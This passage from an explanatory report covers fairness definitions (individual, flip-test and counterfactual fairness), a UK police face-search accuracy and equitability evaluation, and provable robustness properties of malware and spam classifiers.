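How much the rule constrains a system depends on the distances chosen. A bank that placed every two customers 1 apart could treat them however it liked. If a regulator gave age no weight, two applicants who differed only in age would be at distance zero, and the bank would have to treat them identically. The bank might answer that age is relevant because thieves prefer to impersonate older people. The mathematics works equally well with the regulator's distances or the bank's.

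Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, it would reflect the truth about who is similar, or otherwise the best approximation society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Publishing the distance would not reveal a security system's model, because many different models can satisfy the same distance, but it would tell fraudsters which traits cannot count against them.

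Applying the rule also takes a lot of work, because a bank with 100,000 customers has about five billion pairs of customers to compare. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that writing down a suitable distance could be infeasible for a large population, and that no method based on sampling can guarantee the rule for every pair.

Individual fairness also does not guarantee group fairness. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in flag rates the rule allows between two groups equals the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to make it match the other. If the distance measure places two groups far apart, a system can obey the rule and still flag one of them far more often. Whoever sets the distance measure therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much inequality between groups is acceptable.

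### Changing only the protected attribute

Researchers who write programs to check models mostly avoid the problem by comparing only people who are identical apart from the protected attribute. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, state the requirement as follows, with *x* for the unprotected features, *z*₁ and *z*₂ for any two values of the protected ones, and *F* for the model's output:

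for all *x*, *z*₁ and *z*₂: the difference between *F*(*x*, *z*₁) and *F*(*x*, *z*₂) is at most ε.

If ε is zero, changing the applicant's sex on the form must not change the output. This flip test needs no measure of distance between people, no data on who was guilty and no population model. It covers every possible record, including ones no customer has ever submitted, and a single counterexample shows that a system fails it. It is therefore a good specification for a verifier, a program that proves a property or finds a counterexample.

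Some models do treat similar people differently. Akash and colleagues examined a network trained on US census records to predict income. The protected attributes had 90 possible combinations, and for a few records, changing only those attributes produced 19 distinguishable outputs.

A model that never receives the protected attribute passes the test automatically, because the inspector has nothing to flip, but it can still discriminate through a proxy, a feature that carries much of the same information. Dwork and colleagues mention a study that predicted whether men were interested in men from the declared preferences of their male friends, so deleting a user's own answer from his profile would hide little. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or not white, uses the address as a proxy.

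Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, show that removing a protected attribute such as ethnicity can create unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges this group, while one that also knows ethnicity can work out how much of the preference comes from aggression and charge only for that.

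### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The flip test changes one entry in a record, whereas this definition also changes whatever the entry would have caused. Formally, with *A* for the protected attribute, *X* for the other features, *U* for unobserved background factors and *Ŷ* for the prediction,

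P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* with *A* set to *a*′ | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction and every alternative value *a*′. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual record is (*x*, *a*).

To calculate the right-hand side, someone must supply a causal model, which lists the background factors and gives an equation for each feature in terms of its causes. In the insurer example, suppose preference for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and *U* is aggression. A member of the group has *X* = 3. The calculation uses the member's actual record to find the background factors (*U* = 2), sets the attribute to its alternative value (*A* = 0), and recomputes everything that depends on it (*X* = 2).

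| | Premium based on *X* | Premium based on *X* − *A* |
|---|---|---|
| Actual driver (*A* = 1, *X* = 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Flip test (*A* = 0, *X* = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual (*A* = 0, *X* = 2) | 2 | 2 |

The premium based on colour alone passes the flip test but is counterfactually unfair, while the corrected premium fails the flip test but is counterfactually fair. An inspector who used the flip test here would approve the wrong product. The literature does not always distinguish the flip test from counterfactual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness with a loan applicant whose race changes while "all other attributes remain constant", which describes the flip test. Akash and colleagues also use "counterfactual" for records that differ only in the protected attributes.

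The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from things the protected attribute does not affect. Such things are scarce, so Kusner and colleagues usually estimate hidden ones. They predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, assuming that race and sex affect test scores but not a student's underlying knowledge. Predictions from estimated knowledge had a typical error about 6% larger than predictions from every feature, including race and sex. Stronger assumptions reduced the difference to about 5%. The loss of accuracy was modest, but when they checked for fairness they assumed that their causal model was true.

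### Objections to the causal model

Nobody can fully test that assumption. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations are "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable. As an illustration, they fitted a model to 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In the model, arrests and searches depend on race and on a hidden factor labelled "Criminality", which they assume is independent of race. They claim no solid theoretical basis for the model, but a police force could adopt a similar one in practice, and the data alone could not prove it wrong.

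Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that the question makes sense for attributes such as race. Imagining the same person with a different race requires a view of what race is. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and social power, it cannot be replaced separately while the person stays the same. They suggest that this leaves only the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which people can actually make, as when experimenters alter the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of perceived race either.

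Experiments seem adequate for a narrow question, such as whether a name alters a fraud score. They help less with the full definition, which requires knowing how a person's whole life, and the record it left, would have differed. Kasirzadeh and Smart add that every causal model reflects someone's point of view, and that two reasonable models can disagree about the same person. The definition therefore depends on the choice of model, just as Dwork and colleagues' definition depends on the choice of distance.

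Another dispute concerns what the definition achieves. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness largely amounts to demographic parity, which means flagging equal shares of each group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. Kusner and colleagues had proved that demographic parity follows under certain conditions, chiefly that the record fully determines the hidden factors. The insurer's corrected premium is such a case, since it depends only on aggression, which is equally common in both groups. Where those conditions hold, the definition has the same weakness as demographic parity when it is applied to accusations and base rates differ.

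### Two account holders and an internet address

Suppose two honest people apply to a bank. Their records are identical, except that one connects from an internet address in country J and the other from one in country K. Among applications otherwise like theirs, the bank has recorded 2% fraud from J and 6% from K. It refuses applications with an estimated risk above 5%, so it refuses the applicant connecting from K. The protected attribute is nationality, which the model never receives.

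Under the definition of Dwork and colleagues, the refusal may be permissible if the distance between applicants counts a country's fraud record. If it doesn't, the two applicants are at distance zero and must get the same decision. The definition also allows a distance to rest on facts the system cannot see, so the two could be at distance zero because both are honest. But then every honest applicant would have to face the same chance of refusal, and the bank could be stricter only with records that no honest person ever has. No detector working from imperfect evidence could do much under that rule.

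The model passes the flip test because it has no input for nationality. If the inspector adds the country of the address to the list of protected attributes, the same model fails, and the bank must stop using that feature. The bank may then find that the language setting and the telephone prefix indicate the country almost as well.

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. In a plausible one, nationality influences where people live, which determines the address they connect from. If the applicant in K were a national of J, he or she would probably live in J, connect from J and be accepted, so the refusal is unfair. For a national of J on a business trip to K, changing the nationality might not change the address, in which case the same refusal would be fair. The definition must hold for everybody, so the learned model does not satisfy it.

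Kusner and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which the modeller declares some causal routes acceptable. In their example, women apply to more competitive university courses than men and are rejected more often. They accept this difference on the assumption that applicants choose their courses freely. The route from nationality through residence to address is harder to justify this way, because most people have little choice about which country they live in.

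The bank can partly test whether the address is evidence of fraud or a stand-in for nationality by comparing applicants of the same nationality who connect from J and from K. If the addresses in K still show more fraud, the address helps predict fraud in a way that nationality does not. If the difference disappears, the address was only standing in for nationality. The comparison requires a record of nationality, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that counterfactual fairness also cannot be applied directly when such data are incomplete.

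The bank's figures also count only the fraud it confirmed, so the higher rate in K may partly reflect closer investigation there. Even with perfect records, the address could be evidence that gangs operate from K and still penalize the honest people who live there. A narrower feature, such as a mismatch between the address and the residence on the application, would keep some of the evidence and put less weight on nationality, but it would disadvantage travellers and migrants more.

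### How good the address data are

So far the example has assumed that the bank's data about addresses are correct. Vakulov (2026), in *When AI Algorithms Decide Who Gets Hacked Next*, claims that location and reputation data for internet addresses have substantial error rates in parts of Africa and Asia, but cites no source. Measurements support the claim about location. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) tested four commercial location databases and found errors of more than 100 kilometres in 66–72% of observations in Africa and 53–61% in Asia, against less than 25% in Europe and the Americas. The gap appeared with every provider, so switching providers does not help, as the Internet Society remarks.

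Most of these errors stay within the right country. Ipregistry's *Mobile IP Geolocation Really Is Worse* reports that the same measurements put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong country. Ipregistry sells location data and so has an interest in reporting a low figure, but *Lost in the Prefix* also finds that most errors in Asia span long distances within one country. These errors therefore affect a rule based on country, like the bank's, much less than one based on city.

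Addresses registered in one part of the world and used in another are an exception. *WHEREIS* (2026) found that the database IPinfo recognized 92% of such address blocks from the North American registry, while its competitor DB-IP recognized 7% of those from the African registry. An honest customer on an unrecognized block could be refused because of the fraud record of a country on another continent.

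Reputation data, which record past abuse from an address, can lead a system to treat equally honest people differently. Many internet providers have too few addresses, so they place hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a shared one. If each user has a 0.1% chance of abusing the connection, a blocklist that includes every address with any recorded abuse would list about 0.1% of addresses with a single user, but about 63% of those shared by a thousand people.

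Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, looked for this effect at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Cloudflare's own software classified almost the same proportion of requests as automated for typical shared and unshared addresses (medians of 4.8% and 4.7%), and on average traffic from shared addresses looked more human. Yet Cloudflare's customers, who set their own limits on traffic, restricted shared addresses three times as often as unshared ones. Sharing is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African addresses have the most users each. The study did not compare restrictions by region, so a regional bias is a strong inference from these two findings.

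Cloudflare's researchers trained a model that distinguishes shared IP addresses from others with 98% accuracy on their test data. A bank could use such a model to give less weight to the reputation of an address that many people use. A regulator could require this under Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness by setting the distance between applicants to zero when they differ only in how many strangers share their address.

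## How a British police face search system was tested for fairness

The bank in the earlier examples is invented, but there are real figures for police face search in Britain. Tests commissioned by the government measured error rates by ethnicity, sex and age, and the testers had to state what they would count as fair.

### Whom a false match harms

The Police National Database stores photographs that British police forces took of people in custody. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts more than 16.5 million facial records in it. Trained officers have been able to search the database by face since 2013, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of a recent inspection. Police now request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, meaning searches made after the event.

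A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a dashcam or social media. The software scores each reference image in the database by how closely it resembles that face and returns a list of the best matches, called candidates. The operator can limit the length of the list and set a minimum score, called a threshold. Without a threshold, the system returns candidates even when the unknown person is not in the database. Officers then examine the list, and the investigator is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

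In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, points out that a false match directly affects someone already in the database, who may become a suspect in a stranger's crime, rather than the unknown person in the submitted photograph. The police inspectorate found custody images in the system that forces should already have deleted, so some of the people in the database should not be searchable at all.

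A second report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), says that a missed match generally has little impact on the person in the photograph. That is reasonable for a suspect, who stays unidentified, but police also use face search to identify missing and dead people, and a miss can then leave a family waiting for an answer.

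### The test of Cognitec's software

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the laboratory to test Cognitec's software, which the Police National Database uses. The report is dated October 2025. It came out that December alongside a government consultation on police use of facial recognition, according to a statement by the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025).

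The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and teenage police cadets, to search about 180,000 reference images. The reference images were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people, and nearly all were real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the reference images included one of the volunteer. The correct match rate is the share of these searches that returned that image. In another 3,914 searches, there was no reference image of the volunteer. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned anyone, so it counts searches rather than people.

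With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. The table sorts searches by the group of the person in the submitted photograph.

| Group | Correct matches at 0.9 | At 0.85 | At 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | At 0.85 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
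| Asian | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
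| White women | 92.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person almost equally often in every ethnic group, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.04% for White subjects to 5.5% for Black subjects. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the rate of correct matches ranged from 87% to 98% across the groups. Setting the threshold therefore also means choosing between unequal false positive rates and unequal rates of correct matches.

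Comparing one characteristic at a time would hide much of this variation. At the threshold of 0.8, the overall false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but it was lower for Asian women than for Asian men. Nearly all the false positives for Black subjects came from photographs of women.

The data show a large gap, but the rate for White subjects is too uncertain to support a precise ratio such as 137 (5.5 divided by 0.04). The rate's standard error, a measure of how far a sample figure may be off, is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that only one of the 168 White volunteers produced a false match.

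Test conditions were also easier than those in police work. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a security camera may catch a blurred face from above. The real database is about 90 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If each reference image added the same small, independent risk of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% with 180,000 images would become about 17% with 16.5 million. The true figure could be quite different, but the table is not a forecast of error rates in use.

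### Three ways to count as equitable

The laboratory says that outcomes should be "broadly equivalent" between groups, because chance alone produces small differences. It considers a system equitable if any one of the following holds:

- Performance does not vary between groups.
- The variation is not statistically significant.
- The variation is inconsequential for the people affected, in the conditions of real use.

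A face search with no threshold can satisfy the first criterion because its false positive rate is 100% for every group, as it would be for a bank that flags every applicant. The criterion also doesn't specify which error rate must be the same for every group. At a threshold of 0.9, the software meets the criterion for false positives, the laboratory's example, but not for correct matches.

By convention, the laboratory calls a gap statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the groups have the same true rate. A real gap may not reach significance in a small sample, which makes the second criterion easier to pass.

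At the 0.85 threshold, 1.2% of searches with photographs of Black women returned a wrong candidate, compared with none for Black men. The laboratory judged the variation in false positives too small to be significant, so the software passed. But the figure comes from only 60 Black women, and several photographs of the same woman tend to produce the same mistake. If errors clustered as much at 0.85 as they did at 0.8, the standard error was roughly 0.95 percentage points, which makes the gap about 1.3 standard errors. It would have to be about two to be significant. With four times as many volunteers and the same error rates, the standard error would have been half as large, and the same software would have failed.

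The software could also have passed at 0.8 if the test had been smaller. The gap between women and men there was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. If the software were equally accurate for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in 40. With half the volunteers and the same rates, the p-value would have been about 0.11, and the gap would have counted as equitable under the second criterion. The laboratory recruited 401 people partly to avoid missing such differences. A supplier testing its own product under the same rule would have a reason to recruit fewer people.

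Researchers who make many comparisons often require stronger evidence for each one, to avoid mistaking chance for a discovery. Under the second criterion, that correction would help the supplier by making an unequal system easier to approve. The laboratory decided that it did not need the correction.

The third criterion comes closest to what matters, and the laboratory's glossary uses it alone to define "equitable". But it doesn't specify how large a difference can be before it has consequences, or how to measure the difference. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the false positive rate fell from 51.0% to 5.5% for Black subjects and from 11.6% to 0.04% for White subjects. The gap shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5, while the ratio grew from about 4 to more than 100. A regulator who compared ratios would prefer the lower threshold,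 although it produces more false matches for both groups. Under Fauss and Choi's ceiling, which limits each group's rate instead of comparing the rates, the higher threshold would be preferable.

### Testing for equivalence

Equivalence testing, a standard method in drug trials, repairs the second criterion by reversing the burden of proof. Before the test, someone chooses a margin δ, the largest gap between groups that would be acceptable. The analysis then assumes that the true gap is at least δ, and the system passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, the tester calculates

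observed gap ± 1.645 × standard error

and requires the whole interval to lie between −δ and +δ. A system whose true gap is as large as the margin then has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

The next table applies both methods to the gap between Black women and Black men at 0.85. It holds the observed rates at 1.2% and zero, varies the number of volunteers, and uses a margin of 3 percentage points. With so few errors, a real analysis would need more exact formulas.

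| Black women in the test | Standard error | Verdict under the significance criterion | Interval for the gap | Verdict under equivalence testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.9 points | Equitable | −1.9 to 4.3 points | Not shown |
| 60 (the actual number) | 0.95 points | Equitable | −0.4 to 2.8 points | Equivalent |
| 240 | 0.47 points | Not equitable | 0.4 to 2.0 points | Equivalent |

Under the significance criterion, a tester can get a favourable verdict by collecting less evidence. With equivalence testing, collecting more evidence makes it easier to show that a system's gap is acceptably small, though measuring a rare error can require a large number of people. Equivalence testing also keeps a system from failing over a tiny gap just because the sample was very large.

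Choosing the margin still requires a judgement about harm. A margin of three points is loose when one group has no errors. With a margin of one point, the software would fail at any sample size, because the observed gap is already larger than that. The chosen margin would supply the number missing from the laboratory's third criterion.

### Whose photographs the police submit

The false positive rates describe the people in submitted photographs, but the people harmed are those in the database who are wrongly returned. They usually but not always belong to the same group as the person in the submitted photograph, because the software tends to confuse people who look alike. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared on the lists. It then recalculated the results for different mixes of submitted photographs, including one that matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England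 and Wales. The figures below are for a threshold of 0.7 and show who the top candidate was when the search wrongly returned someone. The last row gives each group's share of the photographs in the arrest mix, calculated from the arrest numbers in the report.

| | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates, equal mix of photographs | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
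| Wrong candidates, arrest mix | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |
| Share of photographs in arrest mix | 1% | 7% | 1% | 9% | 13% | 69% |

Black women were wrongly listed nine times as often as White men when the test used equal numbers of photographs from each group, but White men were wrongly listed three times as often as Black women when the mix of photographs matched arrests. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of photographs can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does. A police force could buy much better software and still place most of the risk of being wrongly listed on one group, if most of the photographs it submits are of that group.

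However, this finding does not show that the algorithm is fair. In the arrest mix, Black women account for 1% of the photographs but 9% of the wrong candidates, compared with 69% and 29% for White men. Fewer Black women appear on the lists under this mix because police submit fewer pictures of them, not because the software is better at telling them apart.

To calculate the risk to an individual, which neither row gives, one would divide the number of wrong listings in each group by the number of people from that group in the database. The laboratory deliberately balanced its reference images, which suits a comparison of algorithms, but the police did not collect their own images that way. A fairer estimate of who bears the risk would need the real mix of photographs, both those the police search with and those in the database.

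### A threshold raised and then lowered

Police leaders had already acted on the bias and then reversed their decision before the Cognitec report appeared. Biometric Update reports that the laboratory found in 2024 that the software returned more false positives for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police leaders raised the threshold, and both false positives and successful matches fell. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, it lowered the threshold again in response to feedback from officers.

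The Guardian and the journalism unit Liberty Investigates reported that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches yielding a possible match from 56% to 14%, so investigators lost three of every four leads.

It is harder to say how much useful information was lost, because a possible match may be wrong. Many of the missing leads were probably true matches, because poor images of the right person score lower than the clear images of volunteers used in the laboratory's test. In that test, about 92% of true matches still appeared at a threshold of 0.9. If police photographs behaved the same way and the new threshold was no higher than 0.9, true matches could account for only about one of the 42 percentage points lost, and nearly all the missing leads would have been false. To find out how many were true, the police would have had to follow a sample of leads to their outcome under both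 settings. Inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effective their searches were.

The reversal means more false matches but fewer missed ones, and police may reasonably accept some false matches to solve serious crimes. But the benefit goes mainly to investigations and victims, while the extra false matches disproportionately involve Black and Asian people in the database. Under the laboratory's third criterion, someone would have to argue that those matches do people little harm.

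### Can officers catch the mistakes?

The Home Office's *Summary: Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the department wants to remove bias from the algorithms entirely, and that policing is confident that training, processes and operational practices protect the public in the meantime. Police treat a candidate only as a lead, and a person checks it before anyone is arrested. If those checks work, a biased list of candidates wastes officers' time but rarely harms an innocent person. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results don't show whether these safeguards protect the public.

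The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter, and it reported in 2026. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight of retrospective facial recognition* calls face search a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. It credits the police with steps against bias but says they must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the full report as saying that a few officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

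Training looks weak even among the specialists. According to Biometric Update, the Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

The auditing of searches was patchy too. National rules require forces to check 1% of their search records. LBC reports the position of the forces in England and Wales:

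| Audit of face searches | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Had appointed no auditor | 7 |
| Sent incomplete information or none | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 forces had therefore shown that they had followed the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also found mixed results across five forces in an earlier set of audits, *Facial recognition in policing*. One of them, Greater Manchester, had no policy for using the national database, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

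Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, draws a harsher conclusion from the inspection. It argues that police must not keep using the software "at biased settings" with so few safeguards, and that unrecorded searches can make people suspects without any documented reason. It cites earlier wrongful arrests, including one in which police held a man for nine hours. The group accepts that face search may have a place if the law limits it as it limits DNA and fingerprints. But in Home Office research from 2025, cited by POST, 64% of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, though support in principle is weak evidence of whether people would accept unequal errors.

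The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Critics cite wrongful arrests but have no measurements linking them to the difference in error rates. Officers' review of the system's candidates is a plausible safeguard, but the police have no figures on how often it works. Forces would need to record how many wrong candidates officers rejected, and for which groups, before anyone could call the bias inconsequential.

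### The replacement, and live cameras

The Home Office has chosen software from another company, Idemia, for a planned national system. On the same photographs, the lowest score Idemia's algorithm gave a true match was 3,981 and the highest it gave a wrong candidate was 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. Any threshold between those two scores produced no errors, so the National Physical Laboratory considers the algorithm equitable at those thresholds under its first criterion.

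Group differences reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. When the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 6.6% for Black subjects, 3.5% for White subjects and 9.1% for Black women. The algorithm would still have passed the second criterion on ethnicity, because the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), even though the rate for Black subjects was nearly twice that for White subjects. It would have failed on age, because photographs of people under 42 produced significantly more false positives than those of older people. At a very strict threshold, the correct match rate ranged from 92.5% for Black subjects to 97.4% for Asian subjects.

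Idemia's software still looks considerably fairer than Cognitec's. When its overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for White subjects. Cognitec's software, at 2.7% overall, had rates of 5.5% and 0.04%. But a perfect threshold may not exist in police use. Blurred pictures would lower the scores of true matches, and a database 90 times larger would probably contain closer lookalikes, so the scores of true and false matches could overlap. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores and that operators may have to adjust the threshold.

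When the inspectorate reported, the police were still searching with Cognitec's software and had not yet adopted the new one. The inspectorate recommends that the Home Office establish the national system by December 2027.

Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. A false match can lead officers to stop the passer-by instead of the person on the list. The government's *Police use of facial recognition: factsheet* says that an officer decides what to do after an alert, and that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. Thirteen forces had used live facial recognition by November 2025.

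Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from Corsight AI. Biometric Update reports that the force's own assessment found one false match in 383,000 scans. This false alarm rate is very low, but one error is too few to show whether the risk differs between groups. The count also excludes people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. Measuring group differences or missed matches would require a controlled test in which volunteers of known ethnicity, sex and age walk past the cameras, some of them on the watchlist and some not.

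## Properties that have been proved of malware and spam classifiers

The tests of police face search measured errors on a sample of volunteers, so the results might differ with other people or cameras. For some malware and spam detectors, researchers have a stronger kind of result, a mathematical proof that certain changes to a malicious input can never make it evade the detector.

### How attackers evade a detector

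Evasion often takes little effort. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that trivial edits, such as adding invisible metadata, could defeat all the leading detectors of malicious PDF files. Padding a file to about seven million bytes got it past Gmail's scanner. A spammer whose account attracts suspicion because most of its posts contain links can publish harmless posts in between.

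Attackers can also automate the work with a program that makes a random change to the file, submits the new version to the detector, keeps the change if it lowers the score, and repeats until the file passes.

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where the attacker is limited to changes too small for a person to notice. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that this limit makes little sense for malware. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so attackers can change as many as they like provided the program still does its damage. A useful property therefore has to describe which changes attackers can make, because a limit on their size would miss most attacks.

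### Local properties and the PDF classifier

A local property concerns the surroundings of one particular input *x*:

for every *x*′ that the permitted changes can produce from *x*: the detector gives *x*′ the same verdict as *x*.

Researchers check robustness for each file in a test set and report the share of files for which they can prove it. When they also require the verdict to be correct, they call this share the verified robust accuracy.

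The PDF study is an early example from security. A PDF file is a tree of objects, and the main branches, directly below the root, hold the pages, the metadata and so on. The classifier is a small neural network with 3,514 input features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the tree. Chen and colleagues measured the size of a change by the number of main branches it affects, so inserting a thousand harmless pages counts as a change to one branch.

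The branch for pages alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, too many to try. The verifier instead replaces every feature the attacker could change with the range from 0 to 1, and calculates a range that contains every output the network could then produce. If every output in the calculated range would be classified as malicious, no permitted change to the file can evade the detector. Because the calculated range is wider than the true one, the method sometimes fails to prove that a robust file is robust, but it never certifies a file that isn't. Training uses the same calculation to penalize the network for its worst case as well as for its ordinary mistakes.

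| | Ordinary network | Robustly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Malware proved safe against deletions in one branch | 90.25% | 99.68% |
| Malware proved safe against insertions in one branch | 0% | 91.86% |
| Malware proved safe against deletions in two branches | 49.82% | 85.28% |
| Accuracy on unaltered files | 99.95% | 99.74% |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.56% |

The paper's main figure, 92.27%, is the average of its three robustness results. An attacker will choose whichever change works best, so the lowest result, 85.28%, is a better guide to how much protection the classifier gives. The false positive rate increased eightfold, though it still looks small.

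The proofs do not cover attacks outside the three listed kinds, and the study tested several such attacks. An automated attack that could insert and delete anywhere eventually got every malicious file it worked on past the robust classifier, although it needed up to 3.6 times as many feature changes as it did against the ordinary network. Another attack put malicious code inside a harmless PDF. The robust classifier missed all 250 files made this way, because its properties only cover changes to a file that is already malicious. Adding unlimited insertions to the training raised detection of these files to about half, but also raised the false positive rate to 1.89%.

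### Why a global property is more useful in security

Verified robust accuracy also depends on the test files. If a classifier provably detects 92% of last year's malware despite insertions, the figure for next year's could be much lower, because malware changes quickly. Such a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Attackers can also cause it by starting from unusual files for which the property fails.

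*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) requires properties to hold for every possible input. A global property compares two arbitrary inputs, *x* and *x*′, and doesn't depend on a test set, so once proved, it also holds for files or accounts that turn up later. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that global properties are harder to prove because the verifier has to reason about two runs of the model at once. It adds that most verification research still considers local properties.

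### Five global properties

In the formulas below, *F*(*x*) is the model's score for input *x*, and the system flags *x* when the score is at least 0. Scores are usually converted to probabilities with the logistic function, so a score of 0 means a 50% probability that the input is malicious, and a score of 3.9 means 98%.

**Monotonicity** requires that raising a chosen feature *j* never lowers the score:

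if *x* and *x*′ differ only in feature *j*, and *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ, then *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*′).

Cryptojacking websites secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and they often run many parallel tasks called web workers. If a classifier is monotonic in the number of workers, a site can't look less suspicious by adding more. Monotonicity can also apply in the opposite direction, so that gaining followers never makes a Twitter account look more suspicious. Chen and colleagues chose some of these directions by studying 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with more followers cost more, and accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. A spammer would therefore have to pay more for an account whose followers or short name lowered its score.

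**Stability** limits how much one feature can matter:

if *x* and *x*′ differ only in feature *j*, then |*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)| ≤ *c*.

It suits what the study calls low-cost features, which an attacker can set to any value with little effort, such as the share of an account's posts that contain links.

**High confidence** protects only the clearest detections:

if *x* and *x*′ differ only in the permitted low-cost features, and the model gives *x* a probability of at least 98%, then *F*(*x*′) ≥ 0.

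In the Twitter models, the attacker may change one low-cost feature at a time. A spammer whose account is rated 98% likely to be spam can't evade detection by rewriting only the profile description. The model can still use such features in doubtful cases, which greatly improves detection. A detector with this property caught 97.6% of spam links, while one that ignored all low-cost features caught 79.9%.

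**Redundancy** extends this to changes in several features. The designer sorts the low-cost features into groups, and the classifier must still detect a sample it confidently detected unless the attacker changes features in at least two groups. Changing both the total and the daily number of posts would not be enough, because they belong to the same group.

**Small neighbourhood** covers slight changes to everything at once:

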